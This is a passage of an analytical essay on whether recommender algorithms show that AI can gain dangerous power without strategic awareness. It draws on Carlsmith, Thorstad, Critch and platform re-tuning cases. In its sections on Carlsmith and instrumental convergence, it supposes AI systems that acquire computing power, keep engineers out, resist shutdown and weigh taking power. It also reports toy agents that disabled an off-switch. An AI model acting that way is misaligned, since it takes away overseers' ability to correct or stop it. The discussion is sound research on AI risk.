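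The growth model can show how such pressure affects feeds. Suppose two companies each start with 100 units. One ranks purely for engagement and grows by 20% a period, while the other holds back to protect its users and grows by 10%. After ten periods they have 619 and 259 units, and the more careful company's share of the total has fallen from half to about 30%. None of its managers wanted that, and it would have happened under different managers too. Something similar can happen when a government removes one company. Within two weeks of India's ban on TikTok, Instagram was offering Indian users its own feed of short videos.

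This is the best case for saying that power can accumulate without anybody planning it. Each manager may understand their own company's interests well, yet no one has decided that the industry as a whole should capture more of people's time. But the individual companies hold the money, not the market as a whole, and each company has people who know what that money can be used for. Critch himself warns against treating these processes as agents, which he thinks would cause more confusion than it is worth.

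The stories about automated companies don't give an example of a system that accumulates money and computing power without strategic awareness either. Software that manages cash flow and negotiates deals has to represent what money can do. In Critch's fastest story, most of the automated organisations work out within a week that better bargaining algorithms would earn them more, and they make deals to get the computing power to develop those algorithms. These organisations would easily pass Carlsmith's test of strategic awareness. Nobody in the stories represents the combined effect of all the companies until it is too late.

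The choice of unit also affects how to reduce the danger. If the danger comes from particular systems, the remedy is to give each of them better objectives. If it comes from competition, making one system safe may achieve little, and Critch suggests reducing the competitive pressure or designing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He considers the two approaches complementary.

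### The comparison with companies

If we count the recommender and its company as one system, that system's growing power shows little that is new about AI, because companies were gaining power long before they had computers. The East India Company, for example, ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858.

Grace tests the standard argument for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations tend to pursue goals, and it is hard to give them goals that match what people want. They are also far more capable than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future and ruin it. Grace accepts that corporations pose real problems, but people don't generally see them as a threat to humanity's existence. She concludes that the argument proves too much, unless its defenders can say what makes AI different.

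She suggests some differences. Companies consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent, and companies may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. A defender of the AI argument can accept this and add that software might remove those limits. Employees can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, and a company that replaced them with software would lose that restraint, which is more or less what happens in Critch's stories.

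Grace's objection is more damaging to the claim about recommenders. Anyone who counts Meta and its ranking models as one AI system that has gained dangerous power has to explain why a tobacco company and its cigarette machines don't count as one too. Both ranking models and cigarette machines lack strategic awareness, so the difference would have to be something that only ranking models do, such as learning from users' behaviour. Learning makes the company's tool better, but the company still decides what to do with the money.

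The comparison would change if companies came to need very few people. Over the year to September 2026, Meta's workforce shrank by 15% while its third-quarter revenue rose by 26%, so revenue per employee rose by about 48%, to roughly $970,000 for the quarter. Layoffs in May account for much of the drop in staff, and these figures don't show how many decisions software now makes instead of people. Meta still employed 66,775 people at the end of September.

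## How far do operators correct their recommenders in practice?

Meta's managers decide how to spend the money its feeds bring in, and its engineers decide how the feeds rank posts. If a feed does harm, the company can change it. A system whose operator reliably corrects it is much less dangerous than one whose operator can't or won't. To correct a system reliably, the operator needs access to the code, but also has to notice the harm and be willing to fix it even when the fix reduces engagement.

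### YouTube changes what it counts

YouTube switched its recommender from maximising clicks to maximising watch time in 2012. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at the company, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. This is YouTube's own figure, and the company had just decided to stop maximising views. Watch time also suited the business, because people who stay longer see more advertisements. YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in 2016.

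Watch time was also a flawed measure, since people sometimes watch videos they later regret watching. YouTube responded by asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on a video as "valued" only if the video gets four or five. Few viewers answer, so a model predicts the ratings the others would have given.

YouTube was slower to deal with borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules, such as videos that promote fake miracle cures or claim that the Earth is flat. Mark Bergen (2019) reported in Bloomberg's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* that Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer who left in 2016, had proposed keeping such videos out of recommendations. YouTube turned him down, then announced much the same policy in January 2019. People could still find the videos by searching.

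*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how operators usually correct a recommender. People label examples of the unwanted material, engineers train a classifier on the labels, and the recommender lowers the scores of whatever the classifier flags. Stray and colleagues found that operators handle problems one at a time and seldom involve users.

By December 2019, according to YouTube, Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. An independent study, *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020), collected the recommendations that followed videos from more than a thousand popular news and information channels, and found that conspiracy videos had become about 40% less common among them. The figures could both be right,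 since the first measures viewing time and the second measures the share of recommendations. The study at least confirms that YouTube's change to its recommender had a large effect.

Engineers can't always predict how much a demotion will reduce a post's reach. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes a simulation of a post spreading through a network. When the platform made each user 10% less likely to see the post, its reach hardly changed, but a 20% reduction cut its reach to a tenth. Users pass posts on to one another, so a small demotion can stop a chain of shares.

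### Facebook's fixes, delayed and diluted

Facebook presented its 2018 move to Meaningful Social Interactions as a sacrifice. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or some two minutes per daily user. Internal documents suggest that the company also made the change because its staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages of these documents to journalists and regulators in 2021. Drawing on them, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* that users had been commenting and sharing less in 2017.

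The new formula rewarded comments and reshares, and political parties adapted to it. Some European parties told Facebook that they had begun to attack their opponents more. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm.

In April 2020, a Facebook team proposed removing a boost for posts that the model expected to travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already removed it for posts about politics and health. After a meeting with Zuckerberg, the team's leader wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced Meaningful Social Interactions. In BloombergQuint's *How Facebook Algorithms Can Fight Over Your Feed*, a company spokesman said that Facebook rarely reduces the spread of long reshare chains because doing so is a blunt instrument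 that affects harmless speech along with misinformation. That objection is fair, but it differs from the one Zuckerberg reportedly raised.

Facebook took about three years to stop giving extra weight to angry reactions. From 2017 its ranking formula gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found that an employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active on Facebook as before.

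Another fix did reduce engagement. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and trained a model to predict their answers. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in the New York Times' *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that when the recommender strongly demoted posts that the model predicted users would call bad for the world, users saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion, which Facebook adopted. It left more of these posts in the feed but did not reduce visits.

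Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election show how fast the company can act. Within days of the vote, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers, and large mainstream outlets became more prominent in the feed. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but executives replied that they had always meant it to be temporary. The company relaxed some of its measures after the election, then brought several back on 6 January 2021, when a crowd stormed the Capitol.

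Meta also reversed a later correction. In 2021 Facebook began showing people less political content, saying users had asked for this. In January 2025 Meta announced it would bring such content back.

### X and its owner's reach

Twitter, now X, made one of its fastest known recommender changes to get more views for posts by its owner, Elon Musk. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, President Biden's post supporting the Philadelphia Eagles drew about 29 million views, while a similar one by Musk drew about 9 million. Schiffer and Newton reported in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (Platformer, 2023) that some 80 engineers began working on the problem that night. By the next afternoon, they had exempted Musk's posts from the usual filters and multiplied their ranking scores by 1,000.

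X may have boosted Musk's posts again in 2024. Graham and Andrejevic, in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (2024), found that views of his posts rose by about 138% from the middle of July. They couldn't inspect the code, however, and the rise could have another explanation. A gunman shot Donald Trump at a rally around that time and Musk endorsed him, which gave people more reason to read Musk's posts.

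In January 2025 Musk also acknowledged that X was pushing too much negativity, which he said increased the time people spent there but not the time they were glad to have spent. He promised an adjustment, but his announcement gave no figures for judging it.

### Noticing harm

Facebook's staff noticed several kinds of harm. They surveyed users, examined what drew angry reactions and traced reshares. But internal documents are a biased guide to how much an operator notices, because they leave out the harms that staff missed.

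Operators probably miss some harms because their A/B tests, like the experiments on users, can't detect a change that reaches both the treatment and control groups. Facebook learned about the effect on European campaigns because the parties complained. An A/B test would have missed it, since a party writes the same angry post for users in both groups.

Operators also take longer to notice some problems than others. A fall in clicks appears on a company's charts within hours, but it may take a year of research to show that a feed makes some teenagers unhappier, and even then staff can disagree about the cause. So even an operator that takes both kinds of evidence seriously will correct a loss of clicks much sooner.

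### Paying for a fix

The table compares changes with at least some evidence about delay or cost. Each delay starts at the first known warning or the fault itself, whichever came later.

| Change | Delay | Effect on the problem | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time, 2012 | Unknown | Unknown | 20% fewer views at first (YouTube) |
| YouTube limits borderline videos, 2019 | Over two years | 70% less viewing (YouTube); 40% fewer recommendations (outside study) | Unknown |
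| Facebook stops rewarding anger, 2020 | About three years | Less misinformation and violence (Facebook) | None found |
| Facebook strongly demotes "bad for the world" posts | Tested, not adopted | Large reduction (Facebook) | Fewer visits |
| Facebook weakly demotes them, 2020 | Unknown | Smaller reduction (Facebook) | None found |
| Twitter boosts Musk's posts, 2023 | About a day | His posts filled many feeds | Unknown |

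The two versions of the "bad for the world" fix offer the clearest comparison, because the company, the problem and the method were the same. Facebook kept the version that did not reduce engagement. The decision about reshare chains fits this pattern, and so does YouTube's switch to watch time, which reduced one kind of engagement to increase another.

Facebook's reduction in viral videos is the best evidence that operators will correct a recommender even when doing so reduces engagement. The change cut use by two minutes per user per day, a substantial loss that Zuckerberg announced to investors. But he also argued that it would strengthen the business in the long run, so Facebook may have made the change as an investment. The election measures could also have reduced engagement, but Facebook adopted them for a short period under intense public scrutiny.

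These cases are few and selectively reported, since Haugen and the journalists looked for failures and companies publicise their successes. They are enough to reject the idea that operators always fix known harms promptly, but we can't tell from them how often operators accept a real loss to do so.

Fixes may also reduce engagement less than managers fear. Goodrow wrote that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If this is typical, companies have delayed some fixes that would not have reduced engagement at all.

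### A model of updating the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives the mathematical conditions under which regular re-tuning makes a badly specified system safe. In the paper's model, a human cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can't increase every attribute at once.

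One of their examples is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue *r*, the quality of engagement *q*, the diversity of content *d* and the community's well-being *w*. The designer's utility is

*U* = *r* + *q* + *d* + *w*

and users' limited attention imposes the constraint

*r*² + *q*² + *d*² + *w*² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer tells the recommender to maximise only *r* + *q*. Suppose it starts with *r* and *q* at 1 and the other two at 7, and raises *r* and *q* by 0.1 each week. The starting values and weekly increase are invented here, and the rest follows from the two formulas.

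| Week | *r* and *q*, each | *d* and *w*, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 60 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 61 onwards | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first 40 weeks, optimizing the incomplete proxy helps, because revenue and quality start low. After that, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in revenue and quality. The proxy keeps improving, so a designer who watched only it would not see the harm.

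Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually leaves the human worse off, by an arbitrarily large amount. Roughly, the conditions are that the world becomes impossible or undesirable if pushed far enough in any direction, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. In the example, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

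Updating the proxy can prevent the loss. At regular intervals, the human looks at the state of the world and either chooses which attributes the proxy should mention or switches the robot off. The human should choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute divided by the limited resources that increase uses. In the example, the sensitivity of *r* is 1/(2*r*), and likewise for the others. At week 0 this is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so the proxy is well chosen. By week 50 the figures are 0.08 and 0.13, and the designer should tell the recommender to pursue diversity and well-being instead. Utility at week 50 is only half a point below the best possible result, but if the designer waits two years to review the system, it falls to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

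The guarantee of improvement depends on several assumptions:

- The human can see the omitted attributes, knows how much each one matters, and can put any of them into the proxy.
- The robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates.
- The robot is efficient, so it lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the proxy.
- The robot doesn't interfere with the updates.

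Recommenders fully meet the last of these assumptions, because they do nothing to stop an engineer from changing a weight. Platforms are less good at correcting quickly. Parties can change how they campaign within months of a new formula, while Facebook took about two years to cut the weight on reshares. A company could meet the assumption about speed by reviewing its proxy more often or introducing changes more slowly.

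Efficiency is harder to assess. Activity on Facebook did not fall when the company stopped rewarding angry reactions, so some of the harm from the misinformation that came with them seems to have brought it no extra activity. In the model, the guarantee does not hold when harm is this inefficient, because if a robot can destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once.

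The most doubtful assumption is that the operator can see and specify what the proxy leaves out. YouTube tries to do this for individual satisfaction by using star ratings. No similar measure exists for the health of a country's politics, so an operator can't see changes in it and update the proxy in response.

The model also has only one human, who cares about all the attributes. A real platform has an operator, users and a wider public who want different things. If the operator values revenue twice as much as the other attributes, it will push revenue beyond the point that suits everyone else, and re-tuning will give it what it wants. Updates protect the public only to the extent that the operator shares the public's values or someone else makes it act as if it did.

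### Correction from outside

European law gives users a way to avoid personalised ranking. The Digital Services Act requires each platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling (automated analysis of a person's behaviour and characteristics). A feed that lists posts by date would qualify, and so would one that shows everyone the same popular videos.

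The rule leaves the personalised feed as the default, so operators can comply while making the alternative inconvenient. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the personalised feed after they had chosen another. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the apps remember Dutch users' choice. Meta said it would appeal.

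The same act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, and the European Commission has begun to apply this requirement to the design of feeds. In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding against TikTok over features such as infinite scrolling, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In July the Commission made a similar finding against Instagram and Facebook, which covered personalised recommendation among other features, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

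On 6 November 2026 the European Commission turned to TikTok's ranking itself, objecting in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. It also found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the effect on users' well-being and that its attempts to fix the problem had not worked. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that one change the Commission suggested was to stop using viewing time as a signal. The Commission was treating as a cause of harm a signal similar to watch time, which YouTube had adopted in 2012 to fix clickbait.

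These findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. A fine that large could make fixing a feed cheaper than leaving it alone.

American courts have put more pressure on the companies' finances than on their ranking. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms. Meta takes in that much from advertising in about 13 minutes. The verdict matters mainly as a test for thousands of similar lawsuits. A judge refused to overturn it in June, and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies appealed. *Snap settles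 with two teens during trial* (Jones, 2026) reports that the companies have since settled several cases before a jury could decide them. The next test trials should begin in March 2027.

A case in New Mexico dealt more directly with the algorithm. In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million, on top of the $375 million a jury had imposed in March. He limited teenagers to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram and restricted notifications, but he refused to order changes to Meta's algorithm. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he cited the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users publish. Meta said it would appeal.

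Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general later that month does cover the feed, but only by giving teenagers the option of one without personalisation. The settlement needed a judge's approval. According to the Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026), Meta would have four months to offer this option, and an independent auditor would monitor it for ten years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) adds that Meta would have to plan how to correct any serious weakness the auditor found, but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

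The default feed would keep its personalised ranking. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified against the company, objects that the settlement limits how long teenagers use the apps but doesn't address what the apps recommend. In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), he compares the time limits to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day.

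### Whose power is it?

Twitter's engineers took about a day to multiply Musk's reach, and Facebook changed its mix of news within days of an election. These quick changes are further evidence that a feed's power belongs to its operator. They also show that easy correction is not always reassuring, because an owner can use the controls for demoting misinformation to promote himself.

Some fixes are expensive, which complicates this conclusion. A change that reduced Meta's advertising revenue by 1% would cost it about $600 million a quarter. A recommender's success limits its operator in this way, because a company that has budgeted for that income can't freely re-tune its feed, and users who leave may go to a rival.

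That limit doesn't give the recommender any power of its own. An airline may find it too expensive to close its most profitable route, but it is restrained by the behaviour of its customers, competitors and investors, not by the route. Some operators could bear the cost. Zuckerberg declined to launch a fix that would reduce engagement, but he has voting control of Meta, so no shareholder could have removed him for launching it.

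## Do these differences weaken or strengthen the case about advanced AI?

A recommender doesn't resist when its operator switches it off, it controls none of the money it brings in, and engineers can re-tune it within days. These differences have different effects on the three claims that people use recommenders to support: the existence claim (an AI system has already gained dangerous power without strategic awareness), the scaling claim (a more capable optimiser would do more harm) and the scope claim (research should cover more than strategically aware systems). The table shows how much each difference weakens each claim.

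| Difference | Existence claim | Scaling claim | Scope claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance to shutdown | Serious: the system keeps no power | Some: recommenders can't show what a system able to resist would do | Slight: harm can come before the shutdown |
| No control of resources | Serious: the system gains no money or computing power | Some: recommenders can't show what a system with money would do | None: a system can do harm without wealth |
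| Routine re-tuning | Serious: the power looks like the operator's | Slight: a stronger system may be harder to correct | Some: prompt correction limits harm |

### Why Carlsmith leaves such systems out

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems that don't seek power may cause a lot of harm. But he thinks this harm is "more easily limited by the power they already have", and that such systems won't try to keep their power when people try to stop them. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's whole future.

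His example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but a fault in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system doesn't break into other computers to improve its calculations or obstruct the engineers who come to disconnect it. They can replace it after the first bad storm.

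Suppose the same system had strategic awareness. It could work out that more computing power would help it supply town A, and that the engineers' replacement system would send some electricity to town B. It would then have reasons to acquire computers and to keep the engineers out, although nobody had given it either goal. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that a few means are useful for a very wide range of ends. The means usually listed include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources.

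Carlsmith predicts that if an APS system misbehaves by planning in pursuit of faulty objectives, we should expect by default that it will also seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances. He regards this as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. The aware grid system might never consider plans for gaining power, or might rate them very low, and training might encourage such habits. But this would require what he calls "a delicate dance", in which the system consistently overlooks these plans while understanding how well they would work.

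A small calculation can separate the two parts of his argument, which are how much power a system has and whether people can stop it. Each hypothetical system below does one unit of harm in its first month.

| Growth in monthly harm | Months until correction | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| None | 36 | 36 |
| 5% | 36 | 96 |
| None | 120 | 120 |
| 5% | 120 | about 7,000 |

Growth and delay each increase harm, but they increase it far more together, and a system that seeks power tends to cause both. The figures also show that harm can be large without growth or resistance. The systems in the top two rows are identical, and the second does twelve times as much harm only because people took longer to correct it. Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions, and the ranking model did nothing to cause the delay.

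Recommenders therefore fit Carlsmith's account of systems that don't seek power, with one reservation. He asks why people would fail to notice and correct a problem, and the record of re-tuning suggests ordinary reasons why they might. Some harms are hard to see, and an operator may prefer the income to fixing the problem. Neither reason makes correction impossible, so recommenders slightly support his decision to treat strategic awareness as important.

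Some things without awareness are much harder to contain than a faulty grid. Carlsmith mentions pathogens and computer viruses, which are closer to power-seeking agents than nuclear contamination is because they are optimised to copy themselves. A population of bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic without representing what an antibiotic is, and its present size does not firmly limit the harm it may do. Copying and selection can thus produce both growth and resistance without awareness. But recommenders don't copy themselves, and their operators decide which versions to keep.

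### A poor existence proof

Counting influence over a feed as power could save the existence claim, but the claim would then depend on whether that influence is dangerous. The evidence that it is dangerous is weaker than the evidence that recommenders change what people see.

How a system gained its influence also matters. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, list several ways AI systems might acquire power: they might be far more capable than people, they might become very numerous and cooperate, or people might hand them power because they are useful. Their example of a handover is a military giving AI control of its drones. A handover can be dangerous, since such a system could kill many people without any internal representation of power. But this wouldn't be blind accumulation, because the generals would have given the system its power, just as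 operators give recommenders their place in the feed.

A game of hide-and-seek that Carlsmith describes is better evidence for blind accumulation. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents in a simulated arena with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to use blocks to barricade themselves in a room. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room.

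The hiders had no use for the ramp and took it only because the seekers could use it. It is unclear how much planning was involved, but the agents' environment was limited to the arena, so they had no strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. They still gained control of resources and denied them to their opponents. The agents that learned to disable an off-switch in a grid world likewise kept something like power without understanding it. These toy systems come closer to power without strategic awareness than any recommender does, though none of them was dangerous. The claim that AI can gain dangerous power this way could still be true, but recommenders don't establish it.

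### Do recommenders understate the danger?

A defender of the example can argue that the differences strengthen the case about advanced AI. Recommenders pursue a crude proxy, can only rank posts, and own nothing, yet they change what people see and have done harm that operators took years to correct. A system with an equally poor objective that could also plan months ahead, hold money and obstruct its engineers would presumably do much more harm.

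This is a good reason to worry about advanced agents with bad objectives. But anyone who argues this way gives up the claim that strategic awareness is unnecessary, because the extra danger comes from abilities that a system would mostly use by understanding what they are for. They can't cite recommenders as proof that unaware systems gain dangerous power and then explain recommenders' limited effects by their lack of what awareness would bring. An intermediate system, such as a trading program that used its profits to make larger trades, might have some of these abilities without awareness. That system would be relevant to the claim, but as a separate example from recommenders.

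The comparison with cars also assumes that an advanced agent is a faster version of the same machine. A ranking model that predicted every click correctly could find the best order for existing posts, but it still couldn't hire a lawyer or rent a server. If an operator let the model write posts too, it might become much more persuasive without becoming aware of power, so the scaling claim is plausible for manipulation. It is less plausible that better ranking alone would lead to resistance or the acquisition of resources.

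Greater capability might also remove some faults. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to treating an AI as a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so. A recommender is a fool in this sense, because it doesn't represent the difference between a video someone values and one they regret watching. A system that understood people better could represent it.

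Thorstad develops this point in a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He grants that a reward can be badly wrong if engineers have to code it as a simple instruction, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos, but he denies that we can assume advanced systems will receive their goals this way. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as a machine does in one of Russell's examples. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

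This shows that the model could state the right answer, but not that a system trained hard on a bad measure would act on it. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand what people want, and thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. A recommender that understood perfectly which videos people would regret watching might still show them those videos if its training rewarded only watch time.

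The scaling claim therefore depends on how developers train advanced systems. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that the classic arguments date from a time when the most advanced algorithms did things like rank search results. Language models learned mainly by imitating human text, and they don't behave much like single-minded maximisers. But developers now give reasoning models a second phase of training that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. The article warns that this could make them more like the older optimisers. Recommenders may be a better guide to systems trained to maximise a score than to systems trained to imitate people.

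### Evidence for instrumental convergence has to come from elsewhere

More servers would probably help a recommender's ranking model predict clicks, and money would buy servers, but the recommender pursues neither. This difference between what would be useful to a system and what it pursues is central to Thorstad's criticism.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
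- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that AI threatens humanity depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he thinks its defenders have mostly supported the weaker claims.

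A recommender satisfies Goal Realization without Goal Pursuit, but it isn't a counterexample to instrumental convergence, because Carlsmith's prediction covers only systems that can recognise what power would do for them. The recommender leaves the servers alone because it can't represent them, unlike Thorstad, who leaves the bank alone because of his other values.

Some researchers have tried to support the prediction with mathematics. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, according to the theorem, keeping options open is the best policy for most possible reward functions. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can settle in any of seven situations, one of which is being switched off, and we assign seven different rewards to them at random. Shutdown gets the highest reward in one-seventh of the possible arrangements, and in the rest the agent does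 best by avoiding it.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 60 states and there are six others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 60 of 66 arrangements, or about 91%. By the same reasoning, most agents will choose to enter Dreamland. If so, developers have an easy way to make agents safe. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

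Developers also don't choose rewards at random. Thorstad gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the street. A random swap of values would make that person prefer to rob her, but it isn't just luck that they don't. Bales and colleagues make the related point that both sides of the debate should ask whether power would serve the goals that future systems will actually have. A result about randomly chosen goals may not settle this. But Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even an agent with random desires would be biased towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance, so the idea has some support from decision theory.

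Thorstad complains that the theorems assume almost nothing about AI designers, when we need to know what designers are likely to choose. For recommenders, large companies have chosen crude proxies because these were measurable and profitable, and have sometimes kept them after staff warned of harm. This is evidence that developers may give capable systems poor objectives, but it can't show what a capable system would do with one.

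In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in some earlier work. An AI may have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. He compares an AI's best plan for taking power with its best alternative, using the example of an employee who might steal $10 million from her company. A simplified formula for his framework is that theft pays if

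*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*

where *p* is the chance of success, *A* is what the money is worth to her, *I* is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved, *F* is how bad failure would be, and *S* is how satisfied she would be if she simply kept her job. Suppose *A* is 10, *I* is 3, *F* is 6 and *S* is 2. If her chance of success is 50%, stealing is worth 0.5, so she stays honest. If the chance is 95%, stealing is worth about 6.4 and beats her job easily.

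This helps explain why the classic arguments imagined a superintelligent AI that could take over the world with little effort. Such a system would have little reason to worry about failure, and it would have so many routes to power that it could probably find one it had few objections to. Even a slight preference for having power might then be enough to make it try. For weaker systems, all the terms in the formula matter, and evidence has to come from agents that can compare such options, which excludes recommenders because they have no plans for taking power to evaluate.

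### Harm that lasts after the system has gone

Carlsmith's containment argument is about a system's power, but some harm may continue after the system has lost all its influence. In *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, Lamerton applies this idea to ideologies. Lock-in means that some feature of the world, usually a bad one, stays fixed for a very long time. Lamerton's examples include totalitarian regimes and, less seriously, the QWERTY keyboard.

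Lamerton worries about "anti-rational" ideologies, which survive by disabling criticism of themselves. A recommender might help them without favouring them as such. In Lamerton's example, Alice joins a social network with a slight preference for blue over green. She engages more with posts about blue, so the feed shows her more of them, including some extreme and persuasive ones. Her preference grows stronger, and she sees so little about green that she forgets what it is really like. If a belief already discourages criticism, a feed that removes opposing views protects it from criticism even more.

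The argument doesn't require the recommender to seek power, or to keep running once it has spread an ideology. The X experiment is a modest parallel, since people kept following the accounts that the ranked feed had led them to. If families, schools or laws could sustain the ideology, it could survive without any feed.

Beliefs also differ from the blackout in town B because they can affect the people who are supposed to correct the problem. The blackout doesn't mislead engineers about whether town B has power, but a feed might persuade voters, regulators or its operator's own staff that the ideology it spreads is harmless, and they would then see nothing to correct. This is the most serious difficulty for the containment argument, because people could become less able to notice harm even if the system does nothing to resist correction.

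The evidence that recommenders cause lock-in is weak. Lamerton acknowledges that research on polarisation is inconclusive, and that recommenders may only make existing divisions visible. Personalised feeds also seem better at preserving many beliefs than at entrenching one across a whole society. Groups that see different content can still argue, vote and compete. Lock-in would probably require something that pushed everyone the same way, such as a government that controlled the feed, and then the strategic awareness would come from people in that government. Lamerton warns that attempts to fix feeds could themselves cause lock-in if they suppressed disagreement or put one authority in charge of what people see.

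The argument still supports the scope claim because it identifies a route to lasting harm that the containment argument doesn't rule out. It doesn't show that this route is likely, and a researcher could reasonably spend more time on strategically aware systems while also studying this route.

Carlsmith sketches another way to widen the scope, without using the idea of agency. Suppose a system reliably brings about some outcome in many complex situations. If we expect it to succeed in a new situation where gaining power would promote that outcome, we should expect it to gain power there. He thinks the argument is weaker if training has selected against visible power-seeking. Recommenders give the argument little support because they get clicks only by choosing what to show. A system trained to complete many kinds of task by many means would be a better test.

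### Which differences are likely to last?

Some of a recommender's limits come from the task of ordering posts, and others from current designs, which companies have already begun to change.

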